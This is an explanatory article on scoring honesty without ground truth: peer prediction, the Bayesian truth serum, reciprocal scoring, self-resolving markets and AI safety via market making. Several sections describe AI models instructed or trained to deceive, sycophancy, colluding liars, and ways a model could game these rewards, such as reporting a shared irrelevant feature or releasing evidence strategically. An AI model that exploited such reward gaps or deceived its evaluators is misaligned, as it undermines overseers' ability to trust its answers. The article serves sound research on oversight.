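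In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004; journal version 2005) proposed a different payment, called peer prediction, which rewards an answer for helping to predict someone else's answer. They intended it for cases where no outcome can check an opinion, or where the outcome arrives too late to motivate anyone.

### Turning an answer into a forecast

In their example, half of all products are good. A good product pleases 85% of its buyers and a poor one pleases 45%, so 65% of buyers are pleased overall. A pleased buyer should estimate a 71% chance that another buyer was pleased. A disappointed buyer should estimate a 54% chance, still more than half, so rewarding them for matching another buyer's review favours a false good review.

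Miller and colleagues treat each review as a forecast of another buyer's review. A good review counts as forecasting a 71% chance that the other review is good, and a bad one as forecasting a 54% chance. The site grades the forecast with a proper scoring rule, such as the log score. The disappointed buyer believes the chance is 54%, so the average penalty they expect is 0.69 for an honest review and 0.75 for a false one.

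The method works like rewarding a forecaster on what happened, except that another person's report takes the place of the event. This works if the other person is honest, so honesty is an equilibrium, but there can be other equilibria. If every buyer writes a good review regardless of experience, each loses only 0.34, compared with an average loss of 0.63 when everyone is honest. The site also has to know how often good and poor products please people.

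### Answers that are more common than people expect

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, removes the need for that knowledge by asking each participant for a prediction as well as an answer. An answer earns an information score of

log(share of participants who gave it / average share that participants predicted),

where the average is a geometric mean. Participants also earn a prediction score, which is higher the closer their prediction comes to the actual shares.

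A puzzle that Qiu, Carroll and Allen used in their talk *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* shows how a minority can win. A circle of radius 1 rolls around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many times does it turn before it gets back to where it started? The answer is 4, because going around the large circle adds one turn to the 3 given by the ratio of the radii. Most people say 3. The puzzle appeared in the 1982 SAT, an American college entrance test, and the person who set it got it wrong. Suppose people answer as follows, with scores in bits (logarithms to base 2).

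| Answer | Share who give it | Share they expect to answer 4 | Information score | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 10% | −0.28 | −0.22 |
| 4 | 30% | 25% | 1.19 | −0.01 |

The people who answer 4 know that 3 is tempting, while the people who answer 3 don't expect much disagreement. The correct answer, 4, is therefore more common than the group predicted. But a conspiracy theory with more followers than people realise would earn the same reward.

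*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) describes using the truth serum to train a language model. The researchers showed the model a true-or-false question along with a user's opinion and sampled a group of replies, each containing an answer and a prediction of how the group would answer. Training on the combined score reduced the rate at which the model changed its answer under user pressure from 23% to 4%, and raised its accuracy under that pressure from 80% to 93%. A reward based on gold labels did about as well.

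The benefit disappeared when Mytsyk and colleagues removed the prediction score. A related rule that uses no predictions but rewards rarer answers more also worked, while two rules without that higher reward did not. They conjecture that the higher reward is what reduces sycophancy, although they tested only four rules on one dataset.

The premium should also make the collapses seen with majority voting less likely. Suppose 15 of 16 replies are "false", and all 16 include a prediction that only 1% will be "true". The dissenting reply gets an information score of log₂(0.0625/0.01), or 2.6 bits, whereas a majority vote would give it nothing. But it gets that score whether or not it is right. Because all the replies come from one model, this reward can recover at most what the model already believes.

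### Ranking two experts by who predicts whom

In their 2026 talk at the ICLR machine-learning conference, Qiu and colleagues also described a way to rank experts in pairs without gold labels. Alice and Bob each answer a question and predict the other's answer. Alice ranks above Bob if she predicts his answer correctly and he doesn't predict hers. In the circle puzzle, Alice says 4 and predicts that Bob will say 3, while Bob says 3 and expects Alice to agree. The idea is that a person with more information can simulate a person with less, but not the other way round.

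The rule works only if participants are honest. Alice could dishonestly answer 17, correctly predict Bob's answer of 3, and still rank above him. Qiu and colleagues point out that rewarding people for predicting others while being hard to predict would encourage this, since a participant could predict sincerely but answer the question at random. The rule also assumes that Alice and Bob start from the same background beliefs and reason perfectly from them.

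They solved this by no longer asking Alice for a prediction. Instead, a third participant, Carol, reads Alice's answer and predicts Bob's, and Alice's reward depends on how much her answer helped. A random answer no longer earns a reward, because it doesn't help Carol predict Bob's. They ran their experiments on this version and reported them in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, January 2026).

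### What honesty and lying earn

In the paper's terms, Alice is the source, Bob is the target and Carol is the expert. The source's reward is

log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer),

where the expert supplies both probabilities. Participants take turns as source and target. Subtracting the second term removes the reward for being predictable. If everyone always gives the same answer and the expert knows it, both terms are zero.

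Suppose two participants, the source and the target, answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely to be right. Each participant is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so they agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Before reading the source's answer, the expert assigns a 50% probability to each answer the target could give. After reading it, the expert assigns 68% to the answer that matches the source's. The source therefore scores log₂(0.68/0.5) = 0.44 bits when the two agree and log₂(0.32/0.5) = −0.64 bits when they don't.

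| What the participants do | How often they agree | Source's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | 68% | 0.10 |
| The source lies alone | 32% | −0.30 |
| Both reverse their answers | 68% | 0.10 |
| Both report an irrelevant feature | 90.5% | 0.55 |

The feature in the last row could be whether the question is longer than twenty words. This is true of half the questions and is unrelated to their answers, but each participant detects it correctly 95% of the time. The reward of 0.55 assumes the expert has learned how often the participants now agree. If the expert still predicted 68% agreement, the reward would be 0.34, more than three times the reward for honesty.

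A participant can't gain by being the only one to report the feature, since its answers would match an honest partner's only half the time. But with an expert that expects 68% agreement, reporting the feature scores higher than answering honestly once about 31% of the other participants report it too. If several models pick up this habit from similar training data, the share could pass that level without any of them planning it.

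### What the theorems cover

Qiu and colleagues prove two theorems. The first assumes that each participant has a private answer and that all the participants and experts share the same beliefs about how those answers are related. Honest answers and honest predictions then form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher average payoff.

The first three rows of the table agree with the theorem. The lone liar loses, and the pair who reverse their answers earn the same as the honest pair, which is possible because the theorem doesn't guarantee that honesty earns strictly more. The last row seems to contradict the theorem, but the proof covers only strategies that transform a participant's private answer, for example by reversing it. Such a transformation can't add information about what others will say. A model that reports the length of the question is using information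 other than its private answer.

The theorem would hold if everything a model detects counted as part of its private answer, but an "honest" report would then have to include the length of the question, and the reward would encourage models to pad their answers with anything other models might also include. In free text, a model could give both its true answer and the feature, and earn about 0.64 bits if the others did the same.

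Mytsyk and colleagues prove a similar result for the truth serum, that a group agreeing in advance on one answering rule for everyone can't get a higher information score than it would by being honest. Their model also gives each reply a single private signal about the answer, so it doesn't address a shared irrelevant feature.

The second theorem drops the assumption of shared beliefs. It supposes instead that the beliefs of participants and experts are random draws from one population, and that they don't differ without limit. With enough of both, honesty is nearly an equilibrium, in the sense that nobody expects to gain more than ε by departing from it. With probability 1 − δ, this holds if the numbers of participants and of experts are each at least

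(16(*I*₀ + *L*₀)/ε) × log((*I*₀ + *L*₀)/ε + |*A*|/δ).

*I*₀ limits how strongly one participant's answer can bear on another's, *L*₀ limits how far beliefs can differ, and |*A*| is the number of possible answers. With *I*₀ + *L*₀ = 2, |*A*| = 4, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires nearly 1,500 participants and as many experts. The main training experiment used four participants and one expert, so the theorem doesn't explain its results, though they may still be good evidence for the method.

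### A small expert and a deceptive model

For that experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 subjects and set the correct answers aside. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, and then tried to undo the damage. Four copies of the model, one instructed to deceive, answered each question. The expert was SmolLM, which has only 135 million parameters. They then trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs to prefer the highest-scoring answers over the lowest-scoring ones.

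This restored most of the lost accuracy. It did better than using SmolLM as an ordinary judge or using a judge with 7 billion parameters. The test was favourable in one respect, because three of the four participants supplying the answers had no instructions to deceive. The method also mostly recovered an ability the model had before, and applying it to an undamaged Llama model had little effect.

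The expert receives three earlier questions with Alice's and Bob's answers to each, then a new question with Alice's answer. A program records the probability the expert assigns to each word of Bob's actual answer, then repeats this without Alice's answers. The expert never has to judge whether an answer is correct. The answers included full reasoning and were typically 300 to 1,000 words long, so most of the score came from the reasoning rather than the final result.

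In further tests, honest and deceptive copies of the same model answered questions, and the researchers checked how well each participant's score predicted whether it was honest. Model judges did worse than random guessing when the participants were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap grew, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert.

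Qiu and colleagues explain this with an analogy to a trial. A juror who can solve the case alone gains little from a witness, but a weaker juror has to rely on the witness, so a truthful one helps a lot and a misleading one does a lot of harm. The difference between the truthful and misleading witnesses' scores therefore grows as the juror becomes weaker.

The same effect makes a stronger expert a disadvantage. In a separate test with participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the researchers measured how scores correlated with whether each answer was correct.

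| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million parameters | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers scored higher on average than right ones. Size isn't a reliable way to choose an expert either. When an honest and a deceptive copy of Qwen2.5-7B answered the same questions, the honest copy scored higher 77% of the time with a 1.5-billion-parameter expert from the same family, 44% with a 3-billion one and 74% with a 7-billion one. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several experts on questions with known answers and keeping the best, but choosing the expert this way again requires gold labels.

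How closely peer prediction scores track accuracy also depends on the subject. Across models and subjects, average scores correlated with average accuracy at 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but at only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Peer prediction is therefore least reliable in some subjects that have no proof checker.

### When the liars are not outnumbered

Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems don't cover collusion, but their appendix reports some early tests of it. They varied how many of four Llama participants had instructions to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest participants, but when there were two or three deceivers, they scored better.

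With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher than deceptive ones when half the participants were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were. The researchers also compared honesty with deception for one participant while keeping the others' behavior fixed. That participant scored higher overall when honest, however many of the others were lying.

These deceivers weren't really colluding, though. Each had separate instructions to write something false and convincing, but no instruction to agree on the same falsehood. If three liars invent three different stories, even a few honest answers may predict one another better. That could explain why honest answers sometimes won while outnumbered, but this advantage wouldn't protect against participants who all used the same story or the same irrelevant feature.

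Another worry is that the method just rewards the answers that resemble the largest number of others. Qiu and colleagues tested this with an honest and a deceptive version of models from three families, so that neither group had a majority. They also tested a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback. Smaller experts again did better in both cases. In the talk, they suggest making the pool larger and more diverse, perhaps by including people, but call this a heuristic and not a robust solution.

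### How alike the models are

A diverse pool helps only if its members make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study, examined up to 349 models and found that they often chose the same wrong answer. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors overlapped. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

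Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.391. The number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth is roughly

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

which gives 2.2 for the nine. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When they agreed unanimously, they were right 90.9% of the time.

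With this correlation, two participants in the yes-or-no example who are each right 80% of the time would agree on just over 80% of questions instead of 68%, and each would earn 0.29 bits instead of 0.10. A participant who was always right would agree with them 80% of the time and earn 0.28 bits, slightly less than for making the usual mistakes. In free text, the accurate participant could earn more by mentioning the mistake that others are likely to make, but there is usually no reason to include it in a clear and correct solution.

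Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 open-weight models, partly by training probes to read their internal activity. With one kind of probe, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of probe it rose slightly. They explain this with the formula

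*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates at which the two models accept false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. A less similar partner may also be less accurate, which cancels the benefit.

The newest models share failures too. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and all of them failed the same 17 of 330 competition problems (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%, so pairwise comparisons can understate how often a whole pool fails together. The overlap can be much larger in specialised subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

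Developers can detect some shared errors without gold labels. Gorbett and colleagues show two models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share a mistake. In the worst case the researchers measured, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, and this check could prove that at least 11% were false. The check can't find cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent.

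### Three models learning from the last answer

Peer-Predictive Self-Training, introduced in April 2026, removes the separate expert. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, had three small models from different families answer each maths problem in turn, with each model reading the answers before its own. They treated the last answer as the group's conclusion. Each earlier model then calculated how much its own answer had raised the probability it gave to that conclusion:

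*r* = log Pr(last answer | question, own answer) − log Pr(last answer | question).

Each model trained on its own answer, with a weight of 1/(1 + exp(*r*/3)). The last model trained on the conclusion at full weight. The order changed every epoch (one pass through the data). The table shows accuracy averaged over the three models. The last column is for models that trained on a majority answer instead.

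| Problems | Before training | Peer-Predictive Self-Training | Training on the majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous equations | 15.6% | 18.6% | 15.6% |
| MATH-500, numerical answers | 26.0% | 28.1% | 26.2% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 64.5% | 68.8% | 65.6% |

Feng and colleagues also sampled several solutions from each model and let the other models pick the best. Before training, this could improve accuracy considerably. After training, the largest improvement it could give was 26% to 40% smaller, which they take as a sign that the models had learned what their peers could recognise. The gains levelled off over five epochs. The models trained without the answers but on the same problems later used to test them, so the results don't show how well the gains carry over to new problems.

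It's doubtful that peer prediction caused the improvement. The weight is larger when *r* is lower, which Feng and colleagues describe as correcting models that disagree with the group. But each model trains on its own answer, which makes that answer more probable. An answer with *r* = −6, which made the group's conclusion much less likely, gets a weight of 0.88, while one with *r* = 6 gets 0.12. The formula reinforces the unhelpful answer about seven times as strongly, the opposite of what a peer-prediction reward would do.

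The models may instead have benefited from training on answers written after reading their peers' work, or from the full-weight training on the last answer. The comparison methods differ from this one in several ways, so comparing the results doesn't show which part helped. Feng and colleagues prove that the models converge to the level of the group's conclusions, but the proof assumes that a model improves whenever those conclusions are better than its own answers. If all three models share a misconception, the last answer will probably contain it.

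## Markets and forecasting panels whose questions never resolve

Peer prediction can be used on questions that no event will settle, and many of these are forecasts. A government may want to know how many deaths a mask mandate would prevent, but it will see what happens with the mandate or without it, not both. A scoring rule still has to compare the forecast with something, and designers have tried a second panel's median forecast, the last forecast in a market, and the opinion a person would reach after hearing all the arguments.

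### Two panels that predict each other

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues recruit forecasters with good track records and split them into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster earns more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. A forecaster who expects the other team to be careful and unbiased should also expect its median to be near the truth, so their own best estimate of the truth is a good guess at that median.

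A reward for agreement doesn't guarantee careful forecasting. In Karger and colleagues' example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium, because anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. But if Anna always does the modelling, the others know that someone in the group does, and they all expect careful work to lead to the same number, then only 500 million can win.

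Information that only one forecaster has is a harder problem. Suppose public reports suggest that a disease will cause 100,000 deaths, while a forecaster's own research, which is equally reliable, suggests 200,000. Her best estimate is 150,000. She also expects the other team's private research to average 150,000, so if its members honestly weigh that research against the public figure, their forecasts will average about 125,000, and she should submit that number to earn the most. If everyone reasons this way and cares only about the prize, the forecasts return to the public figure of 100,000.

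Karger and colleagues avoid this in their mathematical model by assuming that forecasters have no shared starting estimate. Their practical remedy is large teams that share what they find. If each member of a team of 50 has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. With a team of 12, the size used in the second study, the chance is 28%.

### How accurate the panels were

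In the first study, in June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to compete for bonuses under different rules. They also recruited 17 "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well in earlier tournaments. Lower scores in the table mean smaller errors.

| What earned a bonus | People | Error of best guesses (median) | Error across the full range of forecasts (median) |
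|---|---|---|---|
| A random draw | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Closeness to the real outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to the real outcome (superforecasters) | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring improved people's best guesses about 95% as much as scoring on real outcomes did. It improved their full range of estimates, which included how low or high the figure might be, about two-thirds as much, a statistically significant shortfall (p = 0.03).

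The superforecasters who served as the reference were competing on real outcomes. The study therefore shows that people will try about as hard to predict good forecasters as to predict events. It leaves open whether two panels would stay accurate if each predicted only the other's forecasts.

The second study tested that arrangement. In summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, first with no sudden change in policy and then under each of 13 policies or combinations of them. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Both put a combination of masks and a three-week stay-at-home order near the top, and a prize for developing a vaccine near the bottom.

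But the forecasters' median prediction for total deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the official count was almost 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, and the count was already close to 317,000 by the end of September. The teams had read many of the same models and news stories, which may explain both why they agreed and why they were wrong in the same direction. Later research supported some of the rankings, such as the low value of banning gatherings of more than 50 people, but found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their true beliefs, by about 15% on average.

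*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) recommended the method for questions about human extinction, where a wrong forecast may go unpenalized for a century. A forecasting tournament on those questions then asked participants to predict one another's forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the superforecasters who predicted others best put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for those who predicted worst. Among subject experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The better predictors may have understood their opponents' arguments, or they may have assumed, as people often do, that others thought as they did. If most participants gave low figures, anyone with a low figure who assumed this would have predicted the group well without understanding any arguments.

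### A market scored against its last forecast

The panels in reciprocal scoring can't see each other's work. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have forecasters arrive one at a time and read all the earlier forecasts before giving their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last forecast then takes the place of the outcome, because whoever made it had the most information. An earlier trader who moved the forecast from *q*₀ to *q*₁ earns

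*r* log(*q*₁/*q*₀) + (1 − *r*) log((1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)),

where *r* is the last forecast. In an ordinary market scored this way, *r* would be 1 or 0, depending on what happened.

Suppose the forecast starts at 50%, and each trader privately sees one piece of evidence that points to the right answer 75% of the time. The first two see evidence for yes. The market closes after the third trader, who gets a flat fee. Payments are in bits.

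| Trader | Forecast | Payment if the third sees evidence for no | Payment if the third sees evidence for yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| Second | 90% | −0.13 | 0.21 |
| Third | 75% or 96% | Flat fee | Flat fee |

Given what the second trader knows, there is a 70% chance that the third will see evidence for yes, so an honest forecast earns her 0.10 on average. If she pretended to have seen the opposite evidence and moved the forecast back to 50%, she would earn 0.05.

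Lying can earn more than honesty when the evidence is weaker. Suppose the evidence is right only 60% of the time and the forecast stands at 80%. A trader who sees evidence for yes should raise it to 86%, which earns 0.016 on average if the next trader's forecast is the last. Lowering it to 73%, as if the evidence had been for no, earns 0.020, because the next trader believes the lie and makes a forecast close to it. If three more traders follow, their own evidence partly corrects the forecast, and lying earns only 0.015, which is less than honesty earns.

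To keep traders from lying to someone who will soon set the reference, Srinivasan and colleagues give the last *k* traders a flat fee and score only the earlier ones. For evidence that is right 60% of the time, their formula, which covers any starting forecast, gives *k* = 6. To average about 20 scored traders, the organisers would close the market with probability 1/26 after each forecast. Each trader then has a 21% chance of getting the flat fee but can't tell in advance whether they will, so they still have a reason to be honest.

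Srinivasan and colleagues prove that if all the traders are honest and believe that the others are, none of them can gain by lying. The proof assumes that traders are perfectly rational and start from the same beliefs. It also assumes that each trader's evidence is somewhat informative but never decisive, and that different evidence leads to different forecasts, so later traders can work out what earlier ones saw. There are other equilibria, but traders have little reason to choose the laziest one, in which everyone repeats the same forecast, because they earn nothing from the formula when nobody moves the forecast.

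The proof also requires the traders' pieces of evidence to be independent once the true answer is fixed. This is a demanding assumption for language models, given that the nine models in Kohli's study were worth only about two independent votes. If all three traders in the first example had read the same mistaken article and each treated it as new evidence, the forecast would have risen from 50% to 75%, then 90%, then 96%. The first two traders would have earned 0.53 and 0.21 bits for the same error.

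Srinivasan and colleagues ran no experiments and describe testing as the most important next step. The survey *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate. Researchers settled the market using its closing prices because the replications were taking too long, and its forecasts later proved 75% correct. According to the survey, this is no evidence for self-resolving markets, because the traders thought they were betting on real outcomes.

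Chen also worked on a successor, *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026), in which traders submit evidence as well as forecasts, and the market settles on the evidence rather than on a reference forecast. If the question is which of two language models is better at a task, traders submit test questions with answers. After a fixed number of test questions, the market picks a winner at random, with better odds for the model that got more of them right. The randomness limits how much any trader can gain by withholding test questions that hurt their side. Someone still has to check the submitted answers, so the result depends partly on a judge's verdict. Hossain and colleagues propose using a language model as the judge and letting traders dispute its decisions.

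### Predicting what a person will end up believing

Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) proposes scoring predictions against a person's final opinion. One model, the market maker, predicts how likely the person will be to answer yes to a question at the end of the process. A second model, the trader, writes an argument to change that prediction as much as possible. The market maker reads the argument and predicts again, and they continue until the prediction stops changing. The person then reads all the arguments and answers. The market maker's reward depends on how close each of its predictions came to this answer, and the trader's on how far each argument moved the prediction. Developers would then discard the trader and use the market maker to answer questions.

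*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) generalises the idea beyond yes-or-no questions. Its example shows why the reward should wait until the end. A person thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening. One fact would raise this to 40%, but further context would bring it down to 20%. An adviser knows both. The table shows how many bits the adviser's information is worth, by the person's own estimate, if someone else will eventually supply any missing context.

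| What the adviser reveals | Value judged on the first reaction | Value judged at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The fact alone | 0.45 | −0.07 |
| The fact and the context | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Rewarding the first reaction trains the adviser to leave out the context. If the reward comes at the end, leaving out the context lowers the adviser's reward, and another model can earn 0.13 bits by adding it. In Hubinger's version, a market maker that expects the context to be revealed later will hardly change its prediction when it reads the fact alone, so a misleading argument earns the trader little.

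This works only if the trader optimizes for its current argument alone. A trader that planned ahead could release its information a little at a time, or push the prediction up and then down, and collect a reward for each movement. Hubinger calls the required short-sightedness myopia and hopes developers can check for it by examining the model's internals.

The conclusion a person reaches after deliberating is a good reference only if deliberation leads towards the truth. Hubinger accepts that people might find some false arguments more convincing than any true one, even after hearing every reply, in which case the market maker would learn to predict the mistake. A reader of the post raised a more extreme case, in which the first argument persuades the person not to read the others. As a partial defence, Hubinger would let the trader question a saved copy of itself about an earlier argument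 and expose any lie it found. This helps only against lies the trader can find, not against arguments that mislead without containing a lie.

Defending the truth may also take more effort than it is worth. In another of Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's examples, an easy argument supports the better of two choices, a second easy argument wrongly refutes it, and the reply that would correct the second takes 100 times as much effort as the choice is worth. No model would gain by making that reply, so none offers the first argument either. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the harm can never exceed the effort of defending the right answer, but they haven't done so yet.

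### When an honest judge gives the wrong reward

In July 2020 Abram Demski questioned whether debate or market making would work even with a completely honest judge. Suppose the judge can add only two numbers at a time, and the models have to total a long list, such as 12, 7, 15, 16, 9, 11, 8 and 13. A good method is for one model to claim that the first four come to 50 and the last four to 41, making 91. An opponent disputes one half, and they keep splitting it until they reach two numbers that the judge can add. The judge does three additions instead of seven.

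Suppose the judge reports which total seems most likely. Early in training, the models are often wrong, so an unsupported claim that one half comes to 50 barely changes the judge's opinion, and the model gets no reward for taking the first step of the right method. Later, when the models are usually right, the judge tends to believe whichever total comes first, because an opponent who disputes it is probably lying. Even a proven error in one step doesn't show that the opponent's total is correct. The judge's honest opinion therefore gives the models little reason to learn the method or to keep using it.

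Demski considered other rules. If the judge treats every unanswered claim as true, the last speaker has an unfair advantage. If the first model to make a provably false claim loses, a model can say that the total is 92 and refuse to break it down, because a judge who can add only two numbers can't prove it wrong.

Christiano replied that the judge's rule should depend on how much of the debate is left. With no steps left, the judge gives a best guess. With four left, the judge assumes that the models could have defended any unchallenged claim in a three-step debate. If the models disagree about a claim, the debate moves to that claim, and the result there decides the reward. The recursive debates described earlier follow a similar rule. Christiano conceded that this assumption about unchallenged claims is false early in training, and that it is still an open question how much a judge can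 infer from them.

Another respondent defended the honest judge but wanted to assign the models their sides in advance, so that going first would no longer signal being right. Demski agreed that this removed much of the difficulty. Assigning sides also means that the models no longer choose the answer they defend.

The list is even harder for market making. A commenter on Hubinger's post points out that a debate judge only has to tell which of two arguments is better, while in market making the person has to reach the right answer from the arguments. For a list of 1,024 numbers, debate needs about 10 steps and market making about 1,000.

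Hubinger's answer was to let the trader cite the market maker's predictions. The person would accept a total for the whole list if it equalled the sum of the market maker's totals for the two halves. A market maker that is right about short lists can then learn to be right about longer ones. But the person has to accept predictions they can't check, which again goes beyond reporting what seems most likely. The commenter objected that an untrained market maker's predictions would be worthless, and that errors could support one another. For example, the model could justify 2 + 5 = 8 by citing its prediction that 8 − 5 = 2, and vice versa. The person can rule out such circular reasoning for lists, because each half is shorter than the whole. It's much less obvious which claims are simpler in a dispute about economic policy.

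The commenter also doubted that training would settle on the truth. If the market maker always predicted the person's final answer immediately, the trader would earn nothing. A trader that revealed evidence at random could make that answer harder to predict and earn something from every argument. Hubinger replied that such a trader wouldn't be myopic in the sense he meant, because it would take into account how its habits had shaped the market maker's training. They agreed that experiments would help.

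### What AI tests exist

Nobody appears to have published a test of reciprocal scoring or self-resolving markets with AI systems in 2025 or 2026. The closest work is probably Feng and colleagues' self-training method, which also used the last answer as the reference. But its weighting favoured the answers that a self-resolving market would penalise, so we can learn little from it about how such a market would work.

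Market making has been tested in some small trials. In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, Holmes (2024) showed that open-weight models could play both roles, but did not train them or measure whether the method worked. In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense and ethics. The same model acted as both market maker and trader, for up to ten rounds. The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from the market maker's first prediction to its last, averaged over each family of models.

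| Models | Questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Common sense (CommonsenseQA 2.0) | Fairness (ETHICS Justice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.7 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Qwen | +6.1 | +6.7 | +10.0 |
| Llama | +5.0 | +0.9 | −0.9 |

Results varied widely around the averages. Most of the Llama gain on TruthfulQA came from the largest model, which improved by 17 points. The larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models got slightly worse on four of the five test sets. Gho and colleagues report that market making had up to 8% higher accuracy than debate, though debate sometimes improved more over its own starting point.

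These runs left out the parts of the proposal meant to reward honesty. Gho and colleagues prompted the models instead of training them, so neither model earned a reward, and no person took part, so the market maker had no final human opinion to predict. Its last prediction may have been better only because it had worked through the question several times. They also stopped a run once the last three predictions were within 0.2 of one another. Predictions of 0.45, 0.60 and 0.45 would pass that test, even though the model had changed its answer twice.
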